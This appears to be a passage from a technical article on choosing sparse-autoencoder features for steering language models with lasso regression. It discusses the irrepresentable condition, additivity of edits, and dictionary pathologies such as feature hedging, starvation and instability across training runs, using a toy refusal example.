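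Two features that are never active on the same prompt can have identical steering columns, because a steering entry doesn't depend on the feature's activation. Ablation entries do depend on it, so for two such features at least one of the two ablation entries in each row is zero, and the average product of the columns is zero.

In the toy model of refusal, the score is intent plus vocabulary, so adding a unit of either feature on every prompt raises every score by 1. The two columns are therefore identical on all four kinds of request, and collecting prompts that separate intent from vocabulary would not help tell them apart. The engineer's edits in that example instead pushed a feature only where it was already active. Their columns are (1, 0, 1, 0) for intent and (1, 0, 0, 1) for vocabulary, which differ once the data include polite harmful requests or harmless ones with alarming words.

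### When the target is a probability

Squared error suits a target such as "raise the score by 2". If the engineer instead wants the model to refuse a request with a certain probability, the usual choice is the logistic loss, which is the negative log-probability of the wanted outcome. Rocha, Wang and Yu (2009), in *Asymptotic distribution and sparsistency for ℓ1-penalized parametric M-estimators*, derived the irrepresentable condition for a wide class of convex losses. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss at the best-fitting coefficients, takes the place of the covariance matrix. Without a constant term, the requirement on each irrelevant feature is

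| H(irrelevant, true) × H(true, true)⁻¹ × signs | < 1

For the logistic loss, each entry of H is again an average product of two columns, but the average weights each prompt by q(1 − q), where q is the probability that the model refuses the prompt after the best-fitting edit. A borderline prompt with q = 0.5 therefore has about 25 times the weight of a clear-cut one with q = 0.99.

Suppose intent is the true feature and the data are ten blatant requests, which the model should refuse 99% of the time, and one ambiguous request, which it should refuse half the time. A unit of intent raises the score by 1 on all eleven. A unit of vocabulary raises it by 1.25 on the blatant requests and by 0 on the ambiguous one, which contains no alarming words. With squared error, the value of the condition is (10 × 1.25)/11 ≈ 1.14, so the lasso wrongly selects vocabulary. The logistic loss weights each blatant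 request by 0.0099 and the ambiguous one by 0.25, so the value is (10 × 0.0099 × 1.25)/(10 × 0.0099 + 0.25) ≈ 0.35, and the condition holds. If intent and vocabulary had coincided on the ambiguous request and differed on the blatant ones, the weighting would have made the condition harder to meet.

Rocha and colleagues assume a fixed number of variables and unlimited data. Ravikumar, Wainwright and Lafferty (2008), in *High-Dimensional Graphical Model Selection Using ℓ1-Regularized Logistic Regression*, allowed more variables than observations. In their guarantee, the required number of observations grows like log p times the cube of the number of true variables, whereas in Wainwright's formula it grows only roughly in proportion to the number of true variables. *Self-concordant analysis for logistic regression* (2009) reaches a condition of the same form and sets a minimum size for the true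 coefficients. *On model selection consistency of regularized M-estimators* (2013) extends the approach to other losses and penalties.

### The same gradient on every prompt

If the gradient is the same on every prompt, each steering column repeats a single number, so all the columns are proportional. More prompts then add no information about which feature to choose.

Suppose that three features raise the score by 1.0, 0.8 and 1.1 per unit, the wanted change is 2 and the penalty k is 0.1. Any one of them can produce the change, so the lasso uses the one with the most effect per unit of penalty, which is the third. Its strength is (2 × 1.1 − 0.1)/1.1² ≈ 1.74, which raises the score by 1.91, 0.09 short of the wanted change. Multiplying that shortfall by the other two effects gives 0.09 and 0.07, both below the penalty of 0.1, so those features stay at zero.

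The lasso selects the third feature over the other two at every penalty low enough to select anything. If the third feature is the mechanism, the irrepresentable condition holds, with a value of 1.0/1.1 ≈ 0.91. The condition fails if the mechanism is the first feature, which gives a value of 1.1, or the second, which gives 1.1/0.8 ≈ 1.38. The lasso therefore finds the mechanism only if the mechanism has the largest effect per unit.

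A feature's effect per unit depends on the unit the engineer chooses. If the third feature's unit is half as long, its effect per unit is 0.55 and the same physical edit incurs twice the penalty, so the lasso moves the whole edit to the first feature, with strength 1.9, even though the model hasn't changed. If the engineer measures each feature in multiples of the highest activation it reaches on ordinary text, and those maxima are 10, 20 and 5 units, the effects become 10, 16 and 5.5, and the lasso picks the second feature. The usual statistical remedy, scaling all columns to equal length, makes the three columns identical here, so the lasso can't choose between them.

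Statisticians haven't settled on the right scale either. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, showed that when variables are either 0 or 1, the share of ones directly affects the fitted coefficients, and the size of this effect depends on the scaling. For the lasso, dividing by the variance reduces the effect but makes the estimates noisier. The ablation column of a feature that is active on few prompts resembles such a variable, so the feature's chance of selection depends partly on how rarely it is active. For logistic and similar losses, Mathur, Moka and Botev (2023), in *Feature Selection in Generalized Linear models via the Lasso*, recompute the scale repeatedly during fitting instead of setting it once at the start.

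Exactly equal gradients are probably uncommon. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual SAE features from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, on up to 64 prompts each and compared how the scores of all possible next words changed. Among features involved in recalling which country a city is in, only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data pushed the scores in a consistent direction. Among features active in copying, rule-following and similar tasks, 3 of 239 did. A feature could still have a steady effect on one chosen score while its effects on the rest of the vocabulary vary. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) describes a similar check for steering, which measures whether adding one unit of a direction has consistent effects across many contexts. Variation across prompts makes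 a fixed edit less reliable, but the lasso can use it to tell features apart.

### Proxies with real effects and mechanisms without them

A feature with no downstream effect has a column of zeros in the effect matrix, so the lasso never selects it, however closely the feature correlates with the behaviour. This excludes inert proxies such as the apology feature in Kazei's experiments.

It does not rule out proxies on the same causal path as the mechanism. Suppose that an alarming-vocabulary feature in an early layer feeds a harmful-intent feature, which in turn feeds a late feature that produces refusal openings. One unit of the late feature raises the score by 1.0. One unit of intent raises the late feature by 0.8 units, and so raises the score by 0.8. One unit of vocabulary raises intent by 1.375 units, and so raises the score by 1.375 × 0.8 = 1.1. These are the same three effects as before.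 The lasso puts the whole edit on vocabulary. If vocabulary's unit were half as long, its effect would be 0.55, and the lasso would put the whole edit on the late feature instead. It doesn't choose intent in either case, because a unit of intent raises the score less than a unit of the late feature does.

Both errors matter in practice. An edit to the early cue depends on the link from vocabulary to intent, which may be missing in other contexts. An edit to the late feature produces only refusal wording, like the refusal direction that Zhao and colleagues tested. Including prompts where one of the links is weaker or absent would make the columns differ.

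The lasso can miss the mechanism entirely when it has parallel paths. Suppose two features each have an activation of 1, and the score is their sum, capped at 1. Removing either feature leaves the score at 1, while removing both takes it to 0. The gradient is also zero, because the sum is above the cap. Both ablation columns are therefore zero, and the lasso selects neither feature, although together they are the whole mechanism.

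Something like this seems to happen in practice. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas a model can adopt, ablating a single SAE feature rarely changed the behaviour tied to it. The study attributes this to redundancy and to SAEs splitting a concept across several features. It used steering instead, because adding signal works even when other features carry the same behaviour. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), when one of three philosophy-related features was suppressed, the model drew on the content of the other two. Pushing all three together put philosophical vocabulary into 32 of 36 texts on unrelated subjects such as recipes and engines, compared with 0 of 45 for one feature at the same coefficient. A stricter control reduced the advantage to a factor of 1.6, and the strongly pushed texts were no longer coherent, so the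 experiment is better evidence that the features share a function than that pushing them together is useful for steering.

Backup paths may also become active only after an edit. Lin and Liu note that studies replacing activations assume there are no such dormant circuits, but seldom state this assumption. A related problem arises when steering is meant to produce a behaviour that is currently absent. If either of two parallel features could produce it, both have real and similar effects, and the lasso may select between them by their scale.

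### What the theorems assume

For an edit, the assumptions behind the support-recovery theorems are as follows:

- The effects of several features add up.
- The dictionary contains the true features.
- There are few of them.
- The irrepresentable condition holds for their columns.
- Each true feature's strength is large enough to detect.
- True coefficients exist in the first place.

### Whether effects add up

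The effects of edits add exactly if the score is a weighted sum of the edited activations plus a constant. The later layers of a transformer are nonlinear, so a large edit to one feature can have a different effect from the one its gradient predicts, and editing several features together can have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects.

Gradients predict the effect of editing a single feature well if the edit is small. Guo and colleagues steered features in four models by a quarter of each feature's natural standard deviation, and the typical prediction was almost exactly right. When they steered as far as the feature's highest observed activation, the predicted direction of change was still right for nearly all features. At five times that distance, most predictions were off by more than half. For ablations that had any effect, the gradient gave the right sign in 91–97%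 of cases.

The same shortcut can fail badly for larger changes. Attribution patching uses gradients to predict the effect of replacing a component's activation with its value on another prompt. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) compared these predictions with the effects of real replacements for one type of component in GPT-2 Large and found a correlation of 0.006. According to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), errors should be largest where the second-order term dominates, and where that happens depends on the model and task.

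An engineer can avoid gradient error by making each edit and measuring its effect, but *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) points out that this takes a separate run for every component on every prompt. With 16,384 features and 194 prompts, that is about 3.2 million runs, compared with 194 backward passes for the gradient estimates. The paper proposes correcting those estimates with a few exact measurements.

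Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested whether the effect of removing several features together is the sum of the individual features' effects. On each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features at one position and removed 384 random subsets of them. They fitted an additive model, with one effect per feature, to 256 of the results and tested it on the other 128. The experiment covered 18 settings, with six behaviours in each of three models. In a separate experiment, they switched 16 published steering directions on and off in 1,024 combinations and recorded the accuracy of Llama-3.1 8B on 1,400 exam questions.

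| | Removing active features | Adding steering directions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation the additive model left unexplained | 0.015 to 0.08 (medians in 18 settings) | 0.64 |
| Rank correlation between predicted and actual effects | 0.98 on average | 0.59 |
| The same, with a term for each pair of features | 0.996 on average | 0.78 |

So an additive model is close to right for removing features that are already active, but poor for combining these steering directions. The steering experiment also differed in spreading its directions over 16 layers and in measuring accuracy, which changes only when an answer flips, so the comparison doesn't show that steering is less additive in general. The unexplained fraction also varied by subject, from 0.22 in engineering to 0.92 in chemistry.

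The effects of edits add up better when the edits are smaller and involve fewer features. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, the unexplained share fell in eight of nine settings. In one small model, the unexplained share for comparing numbers was 0.046 with 6 features and 0.087 with 20. Both findings favour small, sparse edits, but they don't show whether an edit has found the mechanism.

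Ma and colleagues fitted each feature's effect to many joint removals, so each effect is an average over backgrounds in which about half of the other features are missing. Effects measured by removing one feature at a time may not add up as well, despite the low figures for removal. In the example of two backup features, removing either one alone has no effect. But over all four combinations of keeping and removing them, the best additive model gives each feature an effect of 0.5 and leaves a third of the variation unexplained. An engineer who suspects backup paths could therefore fill the effect matrix from random joint ablations, which would give both features non-zero columns.

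Even for a single feature, the effects of removing two parts of its contribution separately may not add up to the effect of removing all of it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits the contribution of each of the 50 most important SAE features into a part along one dominant direction and a remainder, and compares removing the parts separately with removing the whole. Summed over the 50 features, the separate effects came within about 12% of the effect of removing the whole in all nine models. Errors for individual features may be larger, since they can cancel in the sum.

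Additivity also tends to improve in later layers, where less computation remains. For copying a name in Mistral-7B, the unexplained share fell from 0.18 at layer 8 to 0.02 at layer 24, though it rose slightly in Llama-3.1 8B. But near the end of the model, the score is close to a fixed weighted sum of the activations, so its gradient is nearly the same on every prompt. The effect matrix may therefore predict best in the layers where its columns are hardest to tell apart.

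### Missing features, large supports and weak effects

Dictionaries often lack some of the relevant features. Lin and Liu cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data. If a true feature is missing, a lighter penalty doesn't help. In the three-variable example, y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ and x₃ has no effect. If x₁ is not among the candidates, the best fit without a penalty is 1.4x₂ + 2.4x₃. The irrelevant variable gets the larger coefficient, so dropping small coefficients wouldn't remove it either.

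The number of features in the true edit seems to depend on the behaviour. Hoang and colleagues searched for the smallest set of features that could change which country the model assigned to a city. The search kept between 2,828 and 12,900 of about 65,000 features, depending on the SAE. These sets may be larger than necessary, but if the true number were 2,828, Wainwright's formula would require about 65,000 prompts even with independent columns. In contrast, on a task where the model learns labels from the prompt, removing 9 features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing 9 other, similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. For 9 true features, the formula requires about 210 prompts.

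The engineer can't check the irrepresentable condition for the true features without knowing which features those are, but can use the effect matrix to compute the condition's value for any proposed set. Failure is more likely when features are split or lie on a shared path, because their columns tend to be nearly proportional. The variation that Hoang and colleagues found across prompts makes failure less likely.

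Weak effects are a problem for similar reasons. If five features each carry a fifth of the mechanism, each has a column a fifth as long, and all five can fall below a penalty that a single feature would have exceeded. Noise also means something different here. A model gives the same scores for the same input every time, so the unexplained part of the target comes mostly from curvature, interactions and missing features. These errors are systematic, so more prompts of the same kind may not average them out.

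### A wanted change need not have true coefficients

The regression theorems assume that true coefficients generated the outcome. In the search for an edit, the outcome is a behaviour change that an engineer specified, so there may not be a single true coefficient vector to recover.

There may be no edit that achieves the target. If every feature has the same effect on two prompts, and the engineer wants the score to rise by 2 on one and stay the same on the other, the lasso returns the same edit as if the target were 1 on both. Its support is the set of features that reaches a compromise with the lowest penalty, and there is no true support to compare it with. There may also be many edits that achieve the target, as with vocabulary, intent and the refusal opening in the chain above. Edits with the same effects on every fitting prompt form what Joshi and colleagues call an equivalence class,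 and the lasso returns the member with the lowest penalty.

Rocha and colleagues define the true coefficients as those that minimize the expected loss, so they do not need to assume a generating process. Under this definition, the lasso can recover the support of the best-fitting edit for a given loss, dictionary and population of prompts, but that edit may not be the mechanism. The theorem also requires the best-fitting edit to be unique and finite. This condition can fail when the model must always refuse harmful requests and never refuse harmless ones. If some edit separates the two groups perfectly, strengthening it always lowers the logistic loss, so no finite edit is best and only the penalty limits the edit's strength.

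An experimenter can create true coefficients by applying a known sparse edit, recording how the score changes on each prompt, and giving the lasso those changes as its target. The correct support is then known, so the experimenter can count how often the lasso recovers it.

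## Checking the feature dictionary before selecting from it

Even a perfect selection method can only return features in the dictionary. The dictionary usually comes from an SAE, and training an SAE is itself a kind of sparse regression that learns the variables as well as their coefficients. Correlation can therefore distort the candidate features before selection begins. If the dictionary has a feature that blends intent and vocabulary but no separate feature for either, the lasso can't return intent alone.

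### Features that fire together and directions that overlap

Two features fire together if they tend to be active on the same inputs. Their directions overlap if they point partly the same way. The cosine between the directions measures this overlap, and is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. Neither kind of correlation implies the other, since features at right angles can fire together every time and nearly parallel ones may never do so.

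Overlap between two features' directions limits how much their steering columns can differ. Two directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.99 are only 0.14 apart, so on any prompt their steering entries differ by at most 14% of the gradient's length. Whether the features fire together matters for their ablation columns but not for their steering columns. Firing together also influences which directions the SAE learns.

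Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived a condition that links the two kinds of correlation for an idealized SAE with an absolute-value penalty and no encoder errors. It limits the cosine between two features' directions according to how low one feature's activation falls while the other is off. Suppose a feature's activation averages 0.5 and sometimes reaches 0, but never falls below 0.4 while the other feature is off. The cosine can then be at most (0.5 − 0.4)/(0.5 − 0) = 0.2. If the model's own directions have a higher cosine, they are not an optimum of the training objective, and training will move away from them. Features that switch off together can be highly correlated and still be stable.

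### Narrow dictionaries merge correlated features

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied what happens when an SAE has too few features. They generated activations from two true features at right angles in 50 dimensions, each with strength 1 when active, and trained an SAE with room for only one feature. Feature 1 was active on a quarter of inputs, and they varied how often feature 2 was active with it.

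| Relation between the features | Chance of feature 2 when feature 1 is on | Chance of feature 2 when feature 1 is off | What the SAE's one feature learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | Feature 1 alone |
| Feature 2 needs feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | Feature 1 plus about a quarter as much of feature 2 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | A blend with a weak sparsity penalty, feature 1 alone with a strong one |
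| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

This blending is called feature hedging. A stronger penalty prevented it only in the positively correlated case. When the SAE had room for two features, it learned them correctly in both correlated cases.

A short calculation shows why the blend has a lower loss. Suppose a model has one feature for harmful requests and another for weapons, which is active only in harmful requests. Out of ten inputs, three are harmful without weapons, one is harmful with weapons, and six are neither. These are the proportions in one of Chanin and colleagues' own examples. The directions are at right angles, and the SAE's only feature points at an angle t away from "harmful" and towards "weapons". The SAE approximates each input by the nearest point along its direction. The squared error is sin²t on a harmful request without weapons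 and 1 − sin 2t on one with weapons, so the average is

0.3 × sin²t + 0.1 × (1 − sin 2t)

At t = 0, where the SAE has learned "harmful" exactly, the error is 0.1. The error is lowest, at 0.070, when t is about 17 degrees and the direction is 0.96 units of "harmful" plus 0.29 units of "weapons". A slight tilt adds almost no error on the three inputs without weapons, because sin²t is tiny when t is small, while the error on the fourth falls in proportion to t. The irrelevant variable x₃ stayed in the lasso's solution for the same reason. If three inputs mention weapons and only one doesn't, the best tilt is about 40 degrees, which is close to an equal blend.

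Steering this feature by 3 units adds about 2.9 units of "harmful" and 0.9 units of "weapons", but the feature's label would probably mention only "harmful".

Real SAEs show signs of hedging too. Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, continued training, and measured how far the old directions shifted along the new ones, compared with random directions. If the old features had been pure, adding new ones should not have moved them. The shift was largest in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size they tried.

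Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but worsens feature absorption, where a general feature stops firing on inputs that activate a more specific one. For example, a "cities in the USA" feature might not fire on Detroit. Dorrell's analysis explains this by showing that in an optimal dictionary, no feature turns on only while another is active. "Harmful" and "weapons" therefore can't both remain in their original form, and the SAE may instead learn "weapons" and "harmful but not about weapons". Boosting the second wherever it is active would then have no effect on requests about weapons.

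### Too few active features

A large enough dictionary can still learn the wrong features if L0, the average number of active features per input, is too low during training. Researchers often treat L0 as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this with five orthogonal true features in 20 dimensions. Each was active 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. One feature was correlated with the other four, which were not otherwise correlated with each other. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five exactly. They then started another SAE at the correct answer but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that answer, and each of the four learned features picked up a component of the feature it was correlated with. When the correlation was negative, the component was negative too.

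A larger version had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. With an L0 of 18, the SAE blended some features but still learned many correctly. With an L0 of 5, every feature was a blend. The blended dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary at the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error, so better optimization doesn't help. This resembles the three-variable example with a budget of one variable, where x₃ fit better than either true variable.

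Reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide for choosing a dictionary. In these experiments, anyone comparing SAEs by reconstruction error at the same low L0 would have rejected the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude from their tests on Gemma-2-2B that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. If so, many published dictionaries contain features that blend concepts, including negative components of unrelated ones.

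### Overlapping directions and features that never fire

Those toy models kept the true directions at right angles and varied which features fired together. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) instead varied how much the directions overlap. It treats the SAE as a fast approximation to a lasso problem. The outcome is one activation vector, each entry is an observation, and the dictionary's directions are the variables. Language-model dictionaries are overcomplete, meaning that they have more directions than the activations have entries. According to the paper, the irrepresentable condition is "necessarily violated" in such dictionaries.

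That claim is too strong if it refers to overcompleteness alone. Known constructions fit 131,072 directions into 4,096 dimensions with no pairwise cosine above 1/64 in absolute value. By Zhao and Yu's bound, the condition then holds for any 32 active features. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly constructs dictionaries with overlaps low enough for a greedy search to provably recover the active features.

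The claim is more plausible for the dictionaries that SAEs learn. Chaudhry and colleagues trained a standard SAE of that size on Llama 3.1 8B, and the largest cosine similarity between two of its features was 1.000, so it contained near-exact duplicates. When a feature is active and its duplicate is inactive, the condition's value is 1, so the condition fails.

Even then, the failure means the SAE can attribute an activation vector to the wrong features. It doesn't show whether the condition holds for the effect matrix, where the observations are prompts. Duplicate features are a problem there too, because their steering columns are identical.

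In their synthetic test, Chaudhry and colleagues built dictionaries of 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions, with 16 active at a time. All the SAE types worked reasonably well at an overlap of 0, but at 0.9 the standard TopK type left 97.7% of its features permanently inactive, a problem they call feature starvation. TopK keeps only the k most active features on each input.

Their alternative, the adaptive elastic net SAE, borrows from two regression methods. It minimizes

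½ × squared error + λ₁ × Σ wᵢ|hᵢ| + λ₂ × Σ hᵢ²

where hᵢ is the activation of feature i. The weight wᵢ is small for features that have recently been active and large for the rest, so established features shrink less. The squared term makes the solution change more smoothly when directions overlap.

| Test | Never active, TopK | Never active, adaptive elastic net | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, adaptive elastic net |
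|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, overlap 0.9, about 16 active | 97.7% | 40.9% | 0.470 | 0.507 |
| Pythia 70M, about 32 active | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, about 32 active | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, about 128 active | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

With no overlap, the new method kept every feature in use but explained slightly less variance. A feature can be in use without being correct. In the real models, the drop in explained variance was larger, and on Llama with about 32 active features the method explained less than half as much variance as TopK. On Pythia with about 16 active features, it also left more features inactive than TopK did. Chaudhry and colleagues trained both methods without the extra training term that practitioners commonly use to revive inactive features, so the TopK figures may be worse than usual.

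### One direction that dominates the activations

In many models, a few activations are far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that these activations made a single direction account for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. A TopK SAE can reproduce this direction with one aligned feature or with several partly aligned features whose other components cancel. Both solutions fit equally well, so each training run produces a different set of features.

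These features also dominate the usual importance ranking, which orders features by how much the model's predictions worsen when each is removed. Removing one member of a cancelling set leaves the others unbalanced, which makes the predictions much worse. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 highest-ranked features had no match in a second run, far more than in a random sample of 50.

Total variance explained can hide poor reconstruction outside the dominant direction. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside that direction. Some released dictionaries have the same gap between the two scores, although normalizing the activations or leaving out extreme ones largely removes it.

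There are two simple remedies. One is to subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. The other, which works on an existing dictionary, is to exclude any feature whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is at least 0.01. This removed at most 4% of the active features. With either remedy, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features had a match in another run.

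A test with five-feature edits shows how much this matters for selection. A greedy search picked five of the 50 most important features, and the edit replaced their activations with those from a sentence whose subject was plural instead of singular, or the reverse. The edit succeeded if it switched the model's preference between "is" and "are", and if copying activations from a control sentence, where only the number of some other noun had changed, did not switch it. The control excludes edits that track the number of any nearby noun.

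| Model | Original ranking | Aligned features excluded | Direction removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64–65% | 64–65% | 64–65% |

The first three models had no successes until the candidate list changed. The change did not help Gemma-2-2B, where the dominant direction is weaker, because its ranking was already sound. Success rates remained low, which suggests that ranking features by general importance is a poor way to find candidates for a specific behaviour.

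An absolute-value penalty on activations helps by favoring features aligned with the dominant direction. Two features that each have a cosine of 0.5 with that direction need 2 units of activation in total to do what one aligned feature does with 1. Adding this penalty to the GPT-2 SAE raised the share of top features with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%, while reconstruction error and L0 changed by less than 1%.

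### How far features repeat across training runs

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random seed that sets the starting values. A feature counted as reappearing in another run if that run contained a direction whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% reappeared in no more than 5%. Longer training reduced this last share, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

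Feature stability depended heavily on the type of SAE. With an absolute-value penalty, only 0.3% of features were that unstable, but the SAE explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE at a similar L0.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that masking unstable features had little effect on the model's predictions, even when they masked four times as many unstable features as stable ones. This is compatible with the finding that the most important features are the least reproducible, because that pattern holds only at the very top of the ranking. Over whole dictionaries, the study of massive activations also found a weak positive relation between importance and reproducibility.

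Unstable features rarely reappear individually across runs, but the subspaces they span do. A subspace is the set of all combinations of some directions, such as a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. If a mechanism lies in such a subspace, an engineer can reasonably claim to have found the subspace, but not a particular feature within it.

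Finding the same features in repeated training runs doesn't prove they are correct either. The blends in the hedging and low-L0 experiments lower the training loss, so they should also recur across runs.

### When an SAE provably finds the true features

Some proofs show that SAEs can recover the true features under fairly demanding conditions. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) assumes that activations are sums of true features, that the SAE has at least as many features as the model, and that the feature directions barely overlap. The true dictionary then achieves nearly zero loss. The paper's approximation also requires that each of n features be active on at most 1/n of inputs, which means at most one active feature per input on average, whereas real SAEs typically use dozens. Even in this favourable setting,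 other dictionaries can have zero loss without containing any true feature. In the paper's experiments, fixing some of the SAE's features to known directions improved recovery.

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) proved that a specific training algorithm can recover the true features underlying its data. They believe this is the first such result. The algorithm adjusts each feature's activation threshold during training so that the feature fires neither too often nor too rarely. The proof covers data generated as sparse, non-negative combinations of the true features. A more practical variant learned more consistent features than TopK on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, though that model's true features are unknown.

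Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, give conditions that an engineer can check on a trained dictionary. They consider the features that any two real inputs use between them. For every combination z of those features, the vector Dz that the dictionary D builds from it should have about the same length as z itself:

(1 − δ)|z|² ≤ |Dz|² ≤ (1 + δ)|z|²

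Here δ is a small tolerance. The classical version of this condition must hold for every small set of features, and there are far too many sets to check. Nelson and colleagues also require that no two features always fire together. If these conditions hold and reconstruction is good enough, separate training runs should give nearly the same directions and activations.

They report that dictionaries learned in practice approximately satisfy the length condition. This is evidence against the claim that recovery conditions must fail, since a dictionary can satisfy the condition on the combinations that occur even if it fails on others. But a dictionary with duplicate features that both fire cannot satisfy it, because subtracting one duplicate from the other gives a vector of length zero. The guarantee also covers only agreement between runs, not whether the dictionary matches the model's own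 features. Nelson and colleagues prove that identical dictionaries can have different activations, so comparing directions alone isn't enough.

### A correct direction can still be the wrong handle

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested this in a toy model with 22 well-represented true features. In a well-trained SAE, all 22 had a matching direction with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90. Two of these matches never fired when the true feature was present, although their cosines were above 0.999. In a deliberately degraded SAE, 3 of 18 matches were inert in this way. An earlier run had found 17 of 22 inert, but most of those fell short of the 0.90 threshold.

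The two near-perfect matches failed because the toy model stored pairs of features as opposite directions. The SAE learned one direction per pair, and because its encoder passes only positive values, the learned feature activated for one member of the pair but not the other. Ablating it had no effect on the other member, but steering it backwards worked well. In an effect matrix, such a feature's ablation column is zero on prompts about that other member, but its steering column is still useful. In a small check on a published GPT-2 SAE, Bal found one inert feature among seven matches.

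A feature with a clear label isn't necessarily good for steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs across three models and compared how interpretable each SAE's features were with how well the SAE steered the model. The rank correlation was 0.298, which means that the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The correlation disappeared when they selected the features that changed the model's next-word probabilities most.

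### Checks to run first

Training a second SAE with a different seed takes as much compute as training the first, but it identifies most of the unstable features. A feature that reappears in 5% of runs would match in both of two extra runs only once in 400 times. The engineer should compare activations as well as directions, and exclude features aligned with a dominant direction before ranking by importance. If a candidate has no match but its neighbours span the same subspace in both runs, the engineer can treat the whole group as one candidate.

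To check whether candidate features overlap in direction, the engineer needs only a table of the cosines between them. Random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.02 in magnitude, so a cosine of 0.9 is a clear warning that two candidates may be near-duplicates. The engineer can then merge them or report them as interchangeable.

To check for co-firing, the engineer counts how often both features in each candidate pair are active, how often each is active alone, and how often neither is. If one is never active without the other, the engineer needs different prompts to separate them. The counts should come from prompts like those the fix will be used on. Dorrell found that real SAEs satisfied the optimality conditions on their training data but failed them increasingly as the test data became less similar. The engineer can also use the counts to find absorbed and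 inert features, which don't fire on inputs where they should.

To check the sparsity level, the engineer trains SAEs at several values of L0 and computes the average absolute cosine between all pairs of feature directions in each. In the toy models of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, this average was lowest at the true L0, because SAEs trained at the wrong L0 blend features, and the blends share components. On Gemma-2-2B, the L0 chosen this way also gave the best results for detecting concepts from a few features. If L0 changes during training, it should start high. In the toy models, SAEs whose L0 started at 20 and fell to the correct 11 learned the true features, while those that started at 2 and rose kept many blends.

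A known-answer test applies the same training recipe to data whose features are known. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide a ready-made test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Its data include correlated firing, hierarchies and overlapping directions. Training an SAE on it takes 15 to 20 minutes on one high-end GPU. None of the five SAE types they tested recovered the features perfectly. The type with the best features reconstructed the activations poorly. Another type improved its reconstruction by fitting the overlap between directions without learning the true features. The data are built to suit SAEs, so a recipe that fails this test is unlikely to do better on a real model.

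## Selecting features from how they activate

Many researchers choose which features to edit by how they activate, before measuring the effect of any edit. They collect prompts that show a behaviour and prompts that don't, record how strongly each feature activates on both, and rank the features by the difference. Some instead fit a sparse regression that predicts from the activations whether a prompt shows the behaviour. In both cases, they then steer or ablate the top few features. Both methods need only labelled text, and the features they select are often easy to name.

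### Inert features at the top of the ranking

The columns in such a regression hold activations, and the outcome is a label. The lasso theorems still apply, but the "true variables" are now the features that predict the label. Suppose an intent feature drives refusals and is active on 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. Another feature is active on 98% and 2%, but no later layer uses it. This unused feature predicts harmfulness better, so a search limited to one feature selects it instead of the intent feature, even though ablating it has no effect. A search over edits would exclude it because its column in the effect matrix is all zeros. Kazei's apology feature is a real example.

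The unused feature really does predict the label, so collecting more prompts won't rule it out. Neither will methods that limit false selections, such as the knockoffs some researchers apply to SAE features. The ranking can also miss useful features. If an engineer wants a model to refuse requests it now answers, the feature that would cause a refusal may be inactive on every prompt collected. It would then show no difference in activation, however large its steering effect.

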